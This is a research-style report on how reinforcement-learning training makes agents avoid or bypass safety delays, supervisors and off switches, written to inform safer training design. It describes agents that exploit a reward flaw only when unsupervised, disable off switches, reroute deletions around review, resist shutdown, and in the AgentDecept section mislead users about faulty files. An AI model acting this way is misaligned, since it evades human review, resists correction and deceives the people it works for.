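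In an ordinary MDP, several ways of defining the goal of learning lead to the same best policy. Langlois and Everitt show that in a MAMDP they come apart:

| Objective | Algorithm tested | Policy it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization | Evolution strategies | The best policy with the modification in place |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | The best policy for a world without the modification |
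| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | The best policy for a world without the modification |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | One that allows for the modification at later steps but not at the current one |

Evolution strategies try out slightly different policies and keep the changes that earn more reward. They treat everything between the policy and the total reward as a black box, so a modification that lowers the reward counts against a policy just as any other cause of low reward would.

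Bellman optimality is the rule that an action's value equals its reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. P_A doesn't appear in that rule, so changing P_A can't change the solution. This argument is nearly the whole proof, and it covers every kind of modification, including those that depend on the entire policy.

The two versions of Sarsa differ in how they choose the next action for the target. Virtual Sarsa samples it from the agent's policy, as in Orseau and Armstrong's repair, while Empirical Sarsa uses the action that the environment carried out. The empirical objective sometimes has no solution, but Langlois and Everitt prove that when a solution exists, Empirical Sarsa converges given enough exploration.

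An agent can respond in two ways. It can steer the state by moving to a situation where the modification restricts it less, for example by disabling an off switch in advance. Or it can adjust its policy to avoid triggering the modification, for example by behaving well whenever a supervisor is checking. Reward maximization encourages both, but the empirical objective encourages only steering because it treats the current action as certain and accounts for modifications only from the next step on.

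For a safety delay, steering could mean getting an access token for an undelayed API. Adjusting the policy would mean calling the unregistered equivalent U instead of the risky action R to delete something.

### Oversight, an off switch and a bottle of whisky

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in three small environments. In the first, the agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, with a 10% chance of ending up in the other one. Completing the task honestly earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points.

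Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the environment.

| Algorithm | First choice | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
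| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

Agents trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa kept trying to exploit the flaw even though the supervisor repeatedly caught them. Empirical Sarsa's agent avoided the supervised task. Evolution strategies needed far more training data but found a policy that behaves honestly when the supervisor checks and exploits the flaw otherwise. An agent that was honest in both settings would average 1.8.

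Langlois and Everitt say the lowest-scoring agents are arguably the most preferable, because their failed attempts make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. An agent that kept sending risky requests to a reviewer would have the same advantage.

The other two environments come from the AI Safety Gridworlds. In Off-Switch, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first presses a button that disables the switch. In Whisky-Gold, the agent can step onto a bottle of whisky for a small reward, but random moves then replace most of its own, which makes the goal harder to reach. The designers want the agent to leave the switch working and avoid the whisky.

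| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No algorithm did what the designers wanted in both environments. The supervisor and the whisky are the same kind of thing to the learner because each replaces the agent's action with another, so an algorithm allows for both or for neither. The result for Virtual Sarsa in Off-Switch is less certain than the others because individual runs switched between strategies during training.

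### What the training log records

Langlois and Everitt point out that the designer can avoid this trade-off by recording the action the agent chose instead of the one that happened. If the log in Whisky-Gold had held the agent's intended moves, the random moves caused by the whisky would have appeared to be part of the environment, and Q-learning would have learned to avoid the whisky.

The same choice arises with a delay. Suppose R has a blocking delay of 3 steps. The agent requests it at step 0, and the log could hold either of the two middle columns:

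| Step | Requested | Executed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | R | nothing | 0 |
| 1 | (waiting) | nothing | 0 |
| 2 | (waiting) | nothing | 0 |
| 3 | (waiting) | R | 10 |

If the log records executed actions, R and its reward of 10 appear at the same step. Q-learning learns that R is worth 10, more than the 9 it can get from U, however long the delay is. It treats the empty steps as the results of doing nothing. The agent keeps requesting R, and the reviewer sees every deletion.

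If the log records requests, the reward comes 3 steps after R. The delay is now part of the environment, R is worth 8.57, and the agent learns to use U. The two agents have the same algorithm, rewards and delay, and differ only in what the training log records as an action.

This argument is inferred from the results on modified actions, and no experiment seems to have tested it with a delay. A delay is also not quite a MAMDP, because what happens at step 3 depends on a request made at step 0 as well as on the current state and policy. This difference matters little for Q-learning, which can learn from actions chosen in almost any way as long as each logged action has its usual effect.

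The need to try every action in every state is a bigger obstacle. Q-learning learns the value of R in the state where R takes effect. If the state changes during the wait, or includes a list of pending requests, R may never take effect in the state where the agent has to decide. The agent then has no experience of R there, so its estimate of R's value stays at its initial setting. The log of executed actions therefore works best when nothing relevant changes during the wait.

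Empirical Sarsa would behave differently again with a log of executed actions. It would still value R at 10 at the moment of choice, but its values for earlier steps would reflect the empty steps that tend to follow. The agent could therefore learn to avoid jobs that involve deletions, or to set them up where no delay applies.

### Where language models fit

Developers usually train language-model agents with policy-gradient methods such as GRPO, which adjust the policy directly, without a table of values and usually without a separate estimate of R's value.

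Training reinforces the tokens, or pieces of text, that the model wrote. *RetroAgent* (2026), which trains a model to plan how to make chemical compounds, updates the model on its own tokens and masks out its tools' results. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, likewise averages the training signal over the model's tokens and gives each attempt one final reward. A tool call is text the model wrote, so the training data contain what the model requested. A deletion that happens later can appear only in a masked tool result or through its effect on the final reward.

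This resembles the log of requests. Waiting for R may or may not lower the final reward. If it does, training makes the request for R less likely, along with everything else the agent did in that attempt. The update depends on the return with the delay in place, so it is close to reward maximization, which encourages both kinds of avoidance.

Tests on other agents support the same conclusion. Leike and colleagues (2017) trained two neural-network agents in a gridworld with interruptions. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, allowed shutdown, while the policy-gradient method A2C learned to resist it. The paper concludes that safe interruptibility does not work with policy-gradient methods. Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether such methods could be adapted.

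Measurements on a language model also show that this kind of training can change when the model calls tools. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) used GRPO to train a model that can call tools while a user is still speaking, with a reward that did not fully credit early calls. In one group of tasks, the share with a call before the user had finished fell from 100% to 21%, while correctness improved. The researchers then raised the bonus for early calls. The drop in early calls under the original reward suggests that a model would also stop taking a slow action that its reward penalized.

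A small experiment by Langlois and Everitt suggests that not every policy-gradient method maximizes reward. Agents chose among three options worth 1, 0 and −1, and a modification made an option less likely to happen the more the policy favored it. Evolution strategies learned to favor the worst option, which made the best one happen more often, and earned 0.55 on average. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the best option and earned −0.46. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, split its choices between the two better options and earned −0.54, the lowest score.

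In that test, the modification acted on the policy's probabilities, so REINFORCE had no separate request to learn from. A language model that calls a tool makes a definite request, so the result probably doesn't carry over to it. The result might carry over if a developer edited the training data to show the commands that were executed instead of the commands the model issued.

### Training with a short horizon

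Since language models mostly learn through policy gradients, researchers have looked for other ways to stop them from learning to get around a control. In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose shortening the period over which training counts rewards. Each action earns credit only for rewards at the same step or soon after, so the agent can't learn a plan whose reward comes much later. To make up for the lost foresight, an overseer judges how useful each action is likely to be in future, and that judgment becomes part of the immediate reward.

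With a horizon of h steps, training tries to maximise

A₀ + γA₁ + … + γ^(h−1) A_(h−1)

where A₀ is the overseer's approval of the current action, A₁ that of the next action, and so on. With h = 1 only the approval of the current action counts.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in two short tasks with language models and in a longer gridworld called Camera Dropbox. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, describes the gridworld and checks its published results. An agent has to put an object into a box under a camera, and it can score twice if it blocks the camera first. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent blocked the camera to score twice in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and a perfect overseer, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

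In practice, an overseer would be less reliable, so Heath replaced the perfect one with a model trained to predict whether an action would lead to intended or exploitative behavior. With the best version of this model, the agent still showed no exploitation, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of cases. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and attributes the failure to too little training. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a learned overseer would do with full training.

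Nobody seems to have combined MONA with a safety delay, but the formula shows the likely effects. Suppose h = 1 and the overseer gives approvals of 10 to R, 9 to U and 7 to S. The approval for R arrives when the agent makes the request, so the agent chooses R however long the delay is. It also has no reason to spend a step looking for a token that would make U possible later, because it gets no credit for what happens after that step.

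Even with a short horizon, the agent can still choose U if U is already available and the overseer prefers it. An overseer who rated R below 9 because it is slow would bring back the switch to U. The same could happen if approval depended on results. Heath explains that the more approval depends on outcomes, the closer MONA comes to ordinary reinforcement learning. An overseer who approved whichever deletion had freed the disk space by a deadline would be rewarding speed again.

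MONA would also remove some behavior an engineer might want. Requesting R early brings reward only several steps later, so the agent would learn to do so only if the overseer thought to approve of early requests. In an online discussion of *MONA*, one participant expected that the method would often lower the observed reward because, unlike ordinary training, it does not optimize that reward.

### Rewards that make agents neutral about time

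Thornley and colleagues take a different approach, aimed at agents that might resist shutdown. They want an agent to perform well in the time it has, without favoring longer or shorter runs. Their reward function, DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories), penalizes an agent for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length.

The agent plays the same task many times in a row without being able to tell the repetitions apart. In repetition i, a score of c earns the reward

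λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

- λ is a number between 0 and 1, set to 0.9 in the main experiments.
- N is how often the agent has already chosen a run of this length.
- k is the number of lengths available, so (i − 1)/k is how often it would have chosen each one if it had divided its runs evenly.
- m is the highest score possible in a run of this length.

Suppose that after 10 repetitions the agent has chosen the long run 8 times and the short run twice. That is 3 more long runs than an even split, so another long run earns 0.9³, or 73%, of its usual reward, while a short run earns 137%. Because the agent can't tell which repetition it is in, its best policy is to choose the length at random and then do as well as it can in the time available.

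Thornley and colleagues tested this in gridworlds where an agent collects coins and can press a button that postpones the end of the run. They scored neutrality from 0, if the agent always chose the same run length, to 1, if it chose each of two lengths half the time. They measured usefulness as the share of available coins the agent collected, given the run length it chose. In their main example, agents trained with an ordinary reward averaged 0.20 for neutrality and 0.94 for usefulness. Agents trained with DReST averaged 0.99 and 0.90, and learned about as quickly.

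Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural networks and language models. They later found that the order of the answer options had partly caused their first results for language models, and reran those tests. In the paper's October 2026 update, four language models chose between written options with different shutdown times. Neutrality was between 0.65 and 0.88 after training with DReST, and at most 0.06 after ordinary training.

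A harder test measured how often the models would accept lower-quality work in order to make a later shutdown more likely. Compared with ordinary training, DReST reduced the share of answers in which they did so by 5 to 20 percentage points, including from 87% to 68% for Qwen3-14B and from 98% to 93% for Gemma 4 12B. The models still made this trade in most cases, and all the choices were hypothetical.

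In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that neutral agents give up performance whenever a longer run would be worth more. The usefulness score does not reflect this loss because it compares an agent only with the best policy for the run length the agent chose. If a short run can earn 10 coins and a long one 100, an agent that picks between them at random averages 55 and still gets the maximum usefulness score. Thorstad notes that the loss can grow without limit as the long run becomes more valuable. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

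DReST would only partly weaken the response to a safety delay. Suppose R has a blocking delay of 10 steps, so a run lasts 11 steps with R and one step with U or S. A neutral agent would choose the long run half the time, however long the delay was. The rest of the time it would still choose U, because U earns more than S in a run of the same length. About half of the deletions would avoid review, compared with all of them for an ordinary agent.

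If the delay is non-blocking and runs have a fixed length, DReST would change nothing, because every option would lead to a run of the same length. Thornley and colleagues intend the discount factor to keep making agents prefer to finish tasks sooner, and that preference causes the switch from R to U.

### An agent that ignores a delay can't plan for it

The obvious objection to making an agent blind to a delay is that it would handle the delay badly. It might start work that depends on a pending deletion. It might also request the same deletion at every step, because its values are the same whether the deletion is in progress or nobody has requested it.

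Orseau and Armstrong raise the same problem for scheduled interruptions. If someone stops a robot for an hour every night at 2 a.m., the robot shouldn't resist, but it should leave its work in a safe condition first. They suggest this may require a completely different solution from theirs.

One reply is that the designer can treat each kind of modification separately. The log could record executed actions for a supervisor's interventions and chosen actions for hardware faults, so that the agent ignores the interventions and learns from the faults. This would solve the problem of the off switch and the whisky, but not the problem of a safety delay, because there the engineer wants the agent to allow for the modification without avoiding it.

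A better reply separates what the agent predicts from what it values. Delayed-Q, the algorithm by Derman and colleagues, already does this for uniform delays. It estimates values for the undelayed task and accounts for the delay only in its forecasts. A similar agent could predict that a volume will still be there for 48 hours, and wait to use the space, while valuing R as if it took effect immediately. A language model might do something similar without a special algorithm, because it can read about the delay in the tool's documentation even if training never rewarded it for avoiding the wait. Neither approach has been shown to work when only one action is delayed.

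Even this agent would gain nothing by requesting R early. An early request is worthwhile only if waiting lowers the return, and that same loss makes U attractive. An engineer who wants the agent to plan ahead therefore has to let the wait count against R and find some other way to keep the agent from using U.

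## Does the training reward count waiting time?

An agent will avoid a slow action or replace it only if waiting reduces its return. In the three-action example, the discount factor causes that reduction. Without discounting or a deadline, the agent keeps choosing R. An agent's response to a safety delay therefore depends partly on how its developer counted time in training.

### When a wait counts as time

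In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025), Yang, He-Yueya and Liang observe that most work on training language-model agents counts turns and ignores how long each one takes. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report from the company MiniMax, defines an action as one completion, the text the model writes before the harness runs its commands. The report treats whatever happens between two completions as part of the environment.

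A 48-hour hold can count as one step or as hundreds, depending on the harness. If the harness pauses the model until the hold ends and then returns the result, the hold is one step. If the model has to keep checking whether the deletion has happened, each check is a step.

Time can enter training in four main ways:

| How time enters training | Harness halts the agent | Agent keeps checking |
|---|---|---|
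| Discount per step | Almost no effect | Each check lowers the return |
| Limit on steps | Almost no effect | No effect until the spare steps run out |
| Limit on clock time | No effect until the spare time runs out | The same |
| Reward for speed, by the clock | Every second counts | The same |

The last two rows assume that the clock runs during the wait. A real 48-hour hold would make each training attempt last two days, so a developer would probably simulate it by having the environment immediately report that two days have passed. The clock then won't include the wait unless the developer adds the 48 hours to it.

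### Why a step limit produces a jump

Suppose a task takes 30 steps, including one use of R, and training ends every attempt after 40 steps. Rewards are not discounted, and the agent checks once per step while it waits.

| Delay on R | Steps needed | Reward with R | Best choice with U | Best choice without U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 30 | 10 | R | R |
| 7 steps | 37 | 10 | R | R |
| 10 steps | 40 | 10 | R | R |
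| 11 steps | 41 | 0 | U | S |
| 12 steps | 42 | 0 | U | S |

Here the reward R keeps its full value for 10 steps and then drops to zero, whereas under discounting it loses a little value with every step. A delay of 7 steps therefore does not reduce the agent's reward, but a delay of 12 steps makes the agent fail. An engineer who tested only delays of 3, 5 and 7 steps would see no effect and might wrongly conclude that the agent would tolerate any delay.

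The jump is less sharp if tasks differ in length. Suppose lengths are spread evenly from 21 to 40 steps and the agent can't tell in advance how long a task will be. Each step of delay then pushes another twentieth of the tasks past the limit, so R is worth 10 − 0.5d on average. U becomes the better choice from 3 steps and S from 7, which happen to be the thresholds for a discount factor of 0.95. An engineer looking only at average results could therefore mistake a step limit for discounting.

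*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which trains agents to fix software, uses a limit like this one. It cut its training limit from 50 steps to 40 because more than 95% of successful runs finished in fewer than 40, but it still allowed 50 in testing. A limit chosen this way is based on how long tasks take without a safety delay, so a delay that used up steps would cause some of the longer successful runs to fail.

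If every attempt in a GRPO group runs out of steps, they all get the same score, so the model can't learn to leave R until some attempts finish the task another way.

### The rewards that developers describe

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes traditional training objectives as rewarding only correctness. If the reward depends only on correctness, there is no discount, and the limits are generous, a delay of seven minutes or 48 hours does not change the value of R.

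Some developers let the reward shrink with the length of the run. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes an agent that learned to research questions on the web. When its final answer was correct, step i earned

r × γ^(T − i)

where r is the reward for the outcome and T is the number of steps in the run. The last step earns the full reward and earlier steps earn less. The agent averaged 23 steps per task. With γ = 0.95, chosen here for illustration, the first step of a 23-step run earns 32% of the outcome reward. If the agent also had to check seven times on a pending action, the run would take 30 steps and the first step would earn 23%.

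Because T counts steps, this decay would discourage a wait that the agent spends checking but would hardly affect one during which the harness halts the agent. Moonshot AI intended the decay to encourage shorter searches, but the announcement includes no comparison run without it, so the size of its effect is unknown.

MiniMax's own training goes further and rewards speed by the clock. One part of the reward is

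r_speed = h(T_completion / T_baseline)

where T_completion is how long the run took, T_baseline is a reference time, and h is a function that falls as the ratio rises. MiniMax added this to encourage the model to run tools and sub-agents in parallel, but a wait imposed from outside would also lower the reward. If a task normally takes 10 minutes and the baseline is 10 minutes, a 7-minute hold raises the ratio from 1 to 1.7.

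Agents would still have an incentive to avoid the hold if the baseline were measured with the hold in place. The baseline would then be 17 minutes, and a run that got around the hold would finish in 59% of that time and earn a higher reward than one that waited.

These examples show that developers differ, but not what is typical. Developers of the strongest closed models publish much less about their rewards. Kimi K2.5 is relatively well documented, but Zhang notes that Moonshot has disclosed too little about the optimizer, data and comparison runs for others to reproduce its training.

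### Charging an agent for every second

Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, apply the earlier idea that waiting costs the agent what it could have earned from other work. They replace the reward r for an action with

r − ρδ

where δ is the time the action takes and ρ is an estimate of the reward per unit of time under a good policy. If ρ is 0.5 points per minute, a 7-minute hold lowers R from 10 to 6.5, just below S. A 48-hour hold would subtract 1,440 points.

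Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write machine-learning programs, using a reward that accounted for how long the programs took, and compared it with the same model trained only on the programs' scores. In a task about identifying who wrote horror stories, the score-only model's example program took 13 seconds and had an error score of 0.727. The time-aware model's program used a simpler method, took 5 seconds and had an error score of 0.469. Across the benchmark, accounting for time in the reward improved results within the same time budget by 19.2% on average, excluding the highest and lowest of the 22 tasks.

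This is fairly direct evidence that penalizing time can change which methods a language model chooses. But the setting differs from a safety delay, because the running time depended largely on the program the model wrote, and nobody made the model wait.

Tian and Yang also had to stop the agent from failing on purpose. A program that crashes on its first line takes almost no time, so it receives almost no time penalty and can score better than a real attempt. They therefore counted every failure as taking the full time limit and gave it a reward of −10. A developer who penalized an agent for a long safety delay might face the same problem, since abandoning the task could score better than waiting for R.

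### A bias towards speed without a speed reward

Time can influence training even when the reward doesn't count it. Yang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write machine-learning programs and rewarded it for their results. Many programs ran at once, and training updated the model as they finished, so faster programs affected it sooner. The programs' running times fell sharply. In one text-classification task, the model came to use a simple method that took less than a second, although slower methods scored higher.

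For example, suppose 100 copies of an agent start together, and each is equally likely to choose R or U. R takes 8 minutes, including a 7-minute hold, and U takes 1 minute. Each copy chooses again, with the same odds, as soon as it finishes. During the first 7 minutes, training receives about 99 results from U and none from R, so it may push the model towards U before any results from R arrive. Slow actions are also more likely to hit a time limit.

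Yang and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each update by the action's duration. The model then found slower methods that scored better, which is good evidence that the training process had caused much of the bias, although running times still tended to fall.

The correction assumes that fast actions keep producing more results in proportion to their speed. This is true at the start of the example, but copies that choose R and U equally often will eventually finish them equally often. Multiplying by duration would then give R too much weight.

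MiniMax controls the same bias with its scheduler. Its training runs last from seconds to hours, and using runs in the order they finish would fill the early batches with short, easy tasks. The scheduler instead takes finished runs only from the oldest part of the queue, for example the first 30%.

A run waiting out a 48-hour hold would eventually stall such a queue. If the developer discarded the run, the agent would learn nothing from it. If the developer counted it as a failure, training would discourage R even though the reward had no term for time.

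### Training a model to meet deadlines

*Timely Machine* comes closest to training agents for slow tools. Its first experiment tested Qwen3 models of six sizes on four text adventure games, with each tool call delayed by about 0, 2, 10 or 50 seconds. With no delay, the 8-billion-parameter model beat the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models on one game under short time budgets, because it worked faster and could make more moves. With the longest delay, all the models made about the same number of moves, and the 32-billion-parameter model did best in every game.

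This shows that tool delays can change which model does best, but not that a model learned to respond to the delays, since these models had learned only from prepared examples.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning with a time limit, T_max. An answer that came too late earned nothing. A correct answer on time earned a fixed reward plus a bonus proportional to

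sin(π/2 × t/T_max)

where t is the time used, including time spent waiting for tools. The bonus rises with t, so the model earns more by using most of its time. With a limit of 60 seconds, a correct answer after 30 seconds earns 71% of the largest possible bonus. A 20-second delay would raise that to 97%, while a 31-second delay would forfeit the entire reward. This reward makes the agent respect a deadline without making it prefer to finish early.

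To test whether the training worked, the researchers gave the model three-quarters of the time it would normally take. The table shows how often it finished on time on AIME, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH (competition problems).

| Training | AIME | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.0% | 36.0% | 48.0% |
| Prepared examples | 46.7% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| Prepared examples, then GRPO without a time limit | 33.3% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
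| Prepared examples, then training with a time limit | 53.3% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the prepared examples. On AIME, reinforcement learning with a time limit added the equivalent of two problems out of 30. Ordinary GRPO had a larger, negative effect, removing most or all of the improvement on the two mathematics tests. A model can apparently lose its ability to meet deadlines when later training rewards only correct answers.

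A result from *Singularity-Bench* (2026), in which AI agents train other models, is consistent with this. Reinforcement learning made the models' runs longer. Under a 600-second limit, the untrained model never timed out, while most of the trained versions timed out 4 to 22 times.

In the *Timely Machine* tests on mathematics and science, the only tool was a timer, so the results concern how long the model reasoned. The trained model also scored much higher than the original on the adventure games, but its training had included all four. Neither test let the model choose between a slow action and a faster equivalent, which is the choice that matters for a safety delay.

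### Putting the cost of time in the prompt

An agent can also be told that time is short without ever having lost reward for being slow. In the *Timely Machine* tests, the other models had the time limit in their prompts but mostly overran it. With three-quarters of the usual time, GPT-5.1 finished 33% of AIME problems, 48% of GPQA questions and 34% of MATH problems on time. DeepSeek-V3.2 finished 75% of MATH problems on time but only 33% of AIME problems. The original Qwen models wrote answers of about the same length however much time they were given.

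Stating a deadline therefore had a weak effect on these 2025 models. A model that overran may have misjudged how much time had passed rather than disregarded the limit. GPT-5.1 rarely used the timer.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, put a much stronger incentive in the prompt. Their benchmark has 477 versions of everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or sorting email, each with some pressure that might lead an agent to mislead the user. For tasks with a faulty tool or file, they wrote a passage warning that extra checks and questions to the user would severely reduce a speed score, and that finishing immediately would multiply a speed bonus by 1,000. They added that the agent could still check the data or tell the user about a problem.

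Under all six kinds of pressure together, the share of runs with a misleading report ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Faulty tools and files were a major source of these reports for several models. In one case, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had to send a resignation letter, but the file was empty, so it wrote its own text, attached it, and did not tell the user.

These results can't show how much the speed bonus contributed. Each task has a comparison version without pressure, but it removes both the fault and the incentive. The benchmark also measures whether the agent's report was honest, so it would not count a check that the agent skipped to save time and then admitted skipping. A cleaner test would keep the fault, remove only the passage about speed, and count the agent's checks.

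The models received no reward during the test, so even a clear effect would reflect behavior they had already learned. It would still matter for safety delays. If a prompt about speed makes an agent skip checks, a user who writes "this is urgent" might lead it to choose U, even if its training never counted waiting time.

### Patience in deployment

Many organisations that use agents can tolerate a wait. Between July and October 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed people who build agents (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2026). Among 53 deployed systems, 66% could take minutes or longer to respond, and 17% had no set limit. Of 20 systems the researchers studied through interviews, 15 could work in the background, some in hourly or overnight batches, and five had to respond in real time.

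An approval step that takes a few minutes would fit many of these systems. A 48-hour hold would be too long for a system that must respond in minutes, though it might suit some that have no time limit.

This tolerance isn't necessarily reflected in the agent's training. Pan and colleagues found that 70% of deployed systems used existing models without further training, so anything those models had learned about time came from their developers' training. A model trained with a speed reward could therefore avoid a safety delay even in a job where nobody minds waiting.

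### Predictions for each kind of clock

The table applies the views about cost, substitution and planning to the three-action example. The two rows that count steps assume the agent keeps checking during the wait, and the clock limit leaves 10 minutes to spare.

| Clock in training | Cost view (only S available) | Substitution view (U available) | Planning view (reason to start R early) |
|---|---|---|---|
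| None | Keeps R | Keeps R | None |
| Discount of 0.95 per step | S from 7 steps | U from 3 steps | Every step saved adds value |
| 40-step limit, 30-step task | S from 11 steps | U from 11 steps | Only to save steps beyond the tenth |
| Clock limit | S beyond 10 minutes | U beyond 10 minutes | Only to save minutes beyond the tenth |
| Charge of 0.5 points per minute | S beyond 6 minutes | U beyond 2 minutes | Every minute saved adds value |

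These predictions come from simple arithmetic and assume that nothing relevant changes during the wait. They suggest that a limit gives an agent much less reason to plan than a discount does. If the delay is 12 steps and the agent has 10 steps to spare within the limit, it only has to do two steps of other work while it waits, and it gains nothing by doing more.

If a delay doesn't change an agent's motive, the agent should keep choosing R however the training reward counts waiting time. When only R is delayed, this prediction holds if waiting time isn't counted, or if there is a time limit and the wait fits within it. But any delay lowers R's value if the reward is discounted over time or reduced by a penalty for waiting.

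On the view that the learning algorithm determines a delay's effect, the table should describe agents trained to maximise total reward, which roughly includes language models trained with GRPO. Q-learning with a log of executed actions would ignore the discount, but a waiting penalty subtracted from R's reward would still affect it. If a limit ended every attempt before R took effect, the log would never contain R, and the agent would have no evidence of R's value.

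## Do agents trained under a delay recover what they could do without it?

An agent whose training reward penalizes waiting time has a reason to avoid a delay, but that doesn't determine how well it can perform under one. If training under a uniform delay restores the performance the agent would have had without it, the delay changes little. Otherwise, the delay also changes which actions are worth attempting, because some actions earn reward only when they are well timed.

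Nearly all the evidence comes from video games and simulated robots, with uniform delays of a fraction of a second to a few seconds.

### The first experiments

*At Human Speed* was, as far as its researchers knew in 2018, the first deliberate test of deep reinforcement learning with delayed actions. They trained agents on six Atari games for 200 million frames, with delays of 0 to 5 steps (up to a third of a second). Longer delays clearly lowered scores in five of the games and gave mixed results in Ms. Pac-Man. Each agent received its queue of pending actions along with the state, so in principle it had the information it needed, but it didn't learn to use it well.

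They then turned to Super Smash Bros. Melee, a fast fighting game in which earlier agents without a delay had beaten professional players. They gave some agents a neural network that predicted, one step at a time, the state in which the next action would take effect. Derman and colleagues later used the same approach in Delayed-Q.

Against the game's built-in computer-controlled fighter, the agents that predicted did slightly worse than those that did not. The researchers attributed this to a weak, mostly deterministic opponent and to the extra time the network took to run and train. But when three agents with a delay of four steps trained against one another, the agent that predicted all four steps beat the other two by a wide margin, including one that predicted two steps ahead.

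The last test was against Professor Pro, then the top player in the UK. At a delay of six steps (a fifth of a second), an agent without prediction, trained for a week, lost all six of its games, while an agent with prediction, trained for three days, won three of eight. At seven steps, a predictive agent trained for ten days won two of seven. These are too few games to prove much. If the two agents at six steps had been equally good, all three wins would have gone to the predictive one by chance about 15% of the time.

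In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) list safety checks among the causes of delay in real systems. They trained two standard algorithms on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a two-legged, a four-legged and a humanoid robot walk. They delayed actions or observations by up to 20 steps and rewards by up to 100.

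Performance fell as the delays grew. Late actions and late observations reduced it by similar amounts, as the equivalence between them predicts. Late rewards had much less effect, and usually had to be about 100 steps late before performance dropped significantly, except with the humanoid, whose performance fell quickly. A safety delay makes both the action and its reward late, and these results suggest that in a fast-moving task, agents usually have more trouble learning to handle the late action.

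### Prediction over long delays

Predicting the present one step at a time has a weakness, because each prediction starts from the previous one and inherits its error. *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* (2025) gives a bound on the resulting loss. With a delay of d steps, the part due to prediction errors is at most proportional to

ε(1 − Lᵈ)/(1 − L)

where ε is the largest error in a single step, and L limits how much a small difference between two states can grow in one step. With L = 1.1, the bound is 11 times ε for a delay of 8 steps, 201 times for 32 steps, and nearly 2 million times for 128 steps. With L = 0.9, it never exceeds 10 times ε. Long delays are therefore most dangerous in unstable systems, such as a robot that is about to lose its balance.

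The researchers instead trained a network to predict every state within the delay at once, without feeding one prediction into the next. Their theory doesn't guarantee that this is more accurate, since the network's error could also grow with the delay. In their tests, however, the network's error grew much more slowly than that of step-by-step methods.

The table shows how well agents using this network controlled three simulated robots. A score of 0% matches random actions, and 100% matches an undelayed agent trained with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for controlling robots.

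| Task | 8 steps | 32 steps | 128 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 35% | 42% | 41% |
| Hopper (hopping on one leg) | 77% | 68% | 20% |
| Walker2d (walking on two legs) | 99% | 64% | 40% |

With a delay of 128 steps, which is about six seconds in HalfCheetah and about one second in the other two tasks, none of the six earlier methods in the comparison scored above 15%. With a delay of 8 steps, the best earlier methods did slightly better than the new one on all three tasks.

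How much performance an agent recovers depends as much on the task as on the method. On three other tasks with a delay of 32 steps, the new method scored 104% at pushing an object, 93% at reaching for a target and 101% at swimming. Every method in the comparison scored at least 82% at reaching. In Hopper, by contrast, an attempt ends when the robot falls, so one badly timed action can lose all the reward that would have followed.

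These agents also had a prediction network that had learned from recordings of runs without a delay, which an agent training under a safety delay might not have. When the network learned from scratch while the agent trained under a 32-step delay, scores on the three tasks in the table fell to between 9% and 11%. When it learned from the recordings first and then kept learning, the scores were 39%, 84% and 96%. Much of the recovery therefore depended on experience of the task without a delay.

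### Judging actions with hindsight

Training can reconstruct some undelayed experience from the agent's log by pairing each action with the state in which it took effect, as Delayed-Q does.

This is easiest in actor-critic algorithms, which train an actor to choose actions and a critic to estimate how good those actions are. Only the actor has to work in real time, so the critic can use information that arrives after the actor has chosen. *At Human Speed* used this method in 2018.

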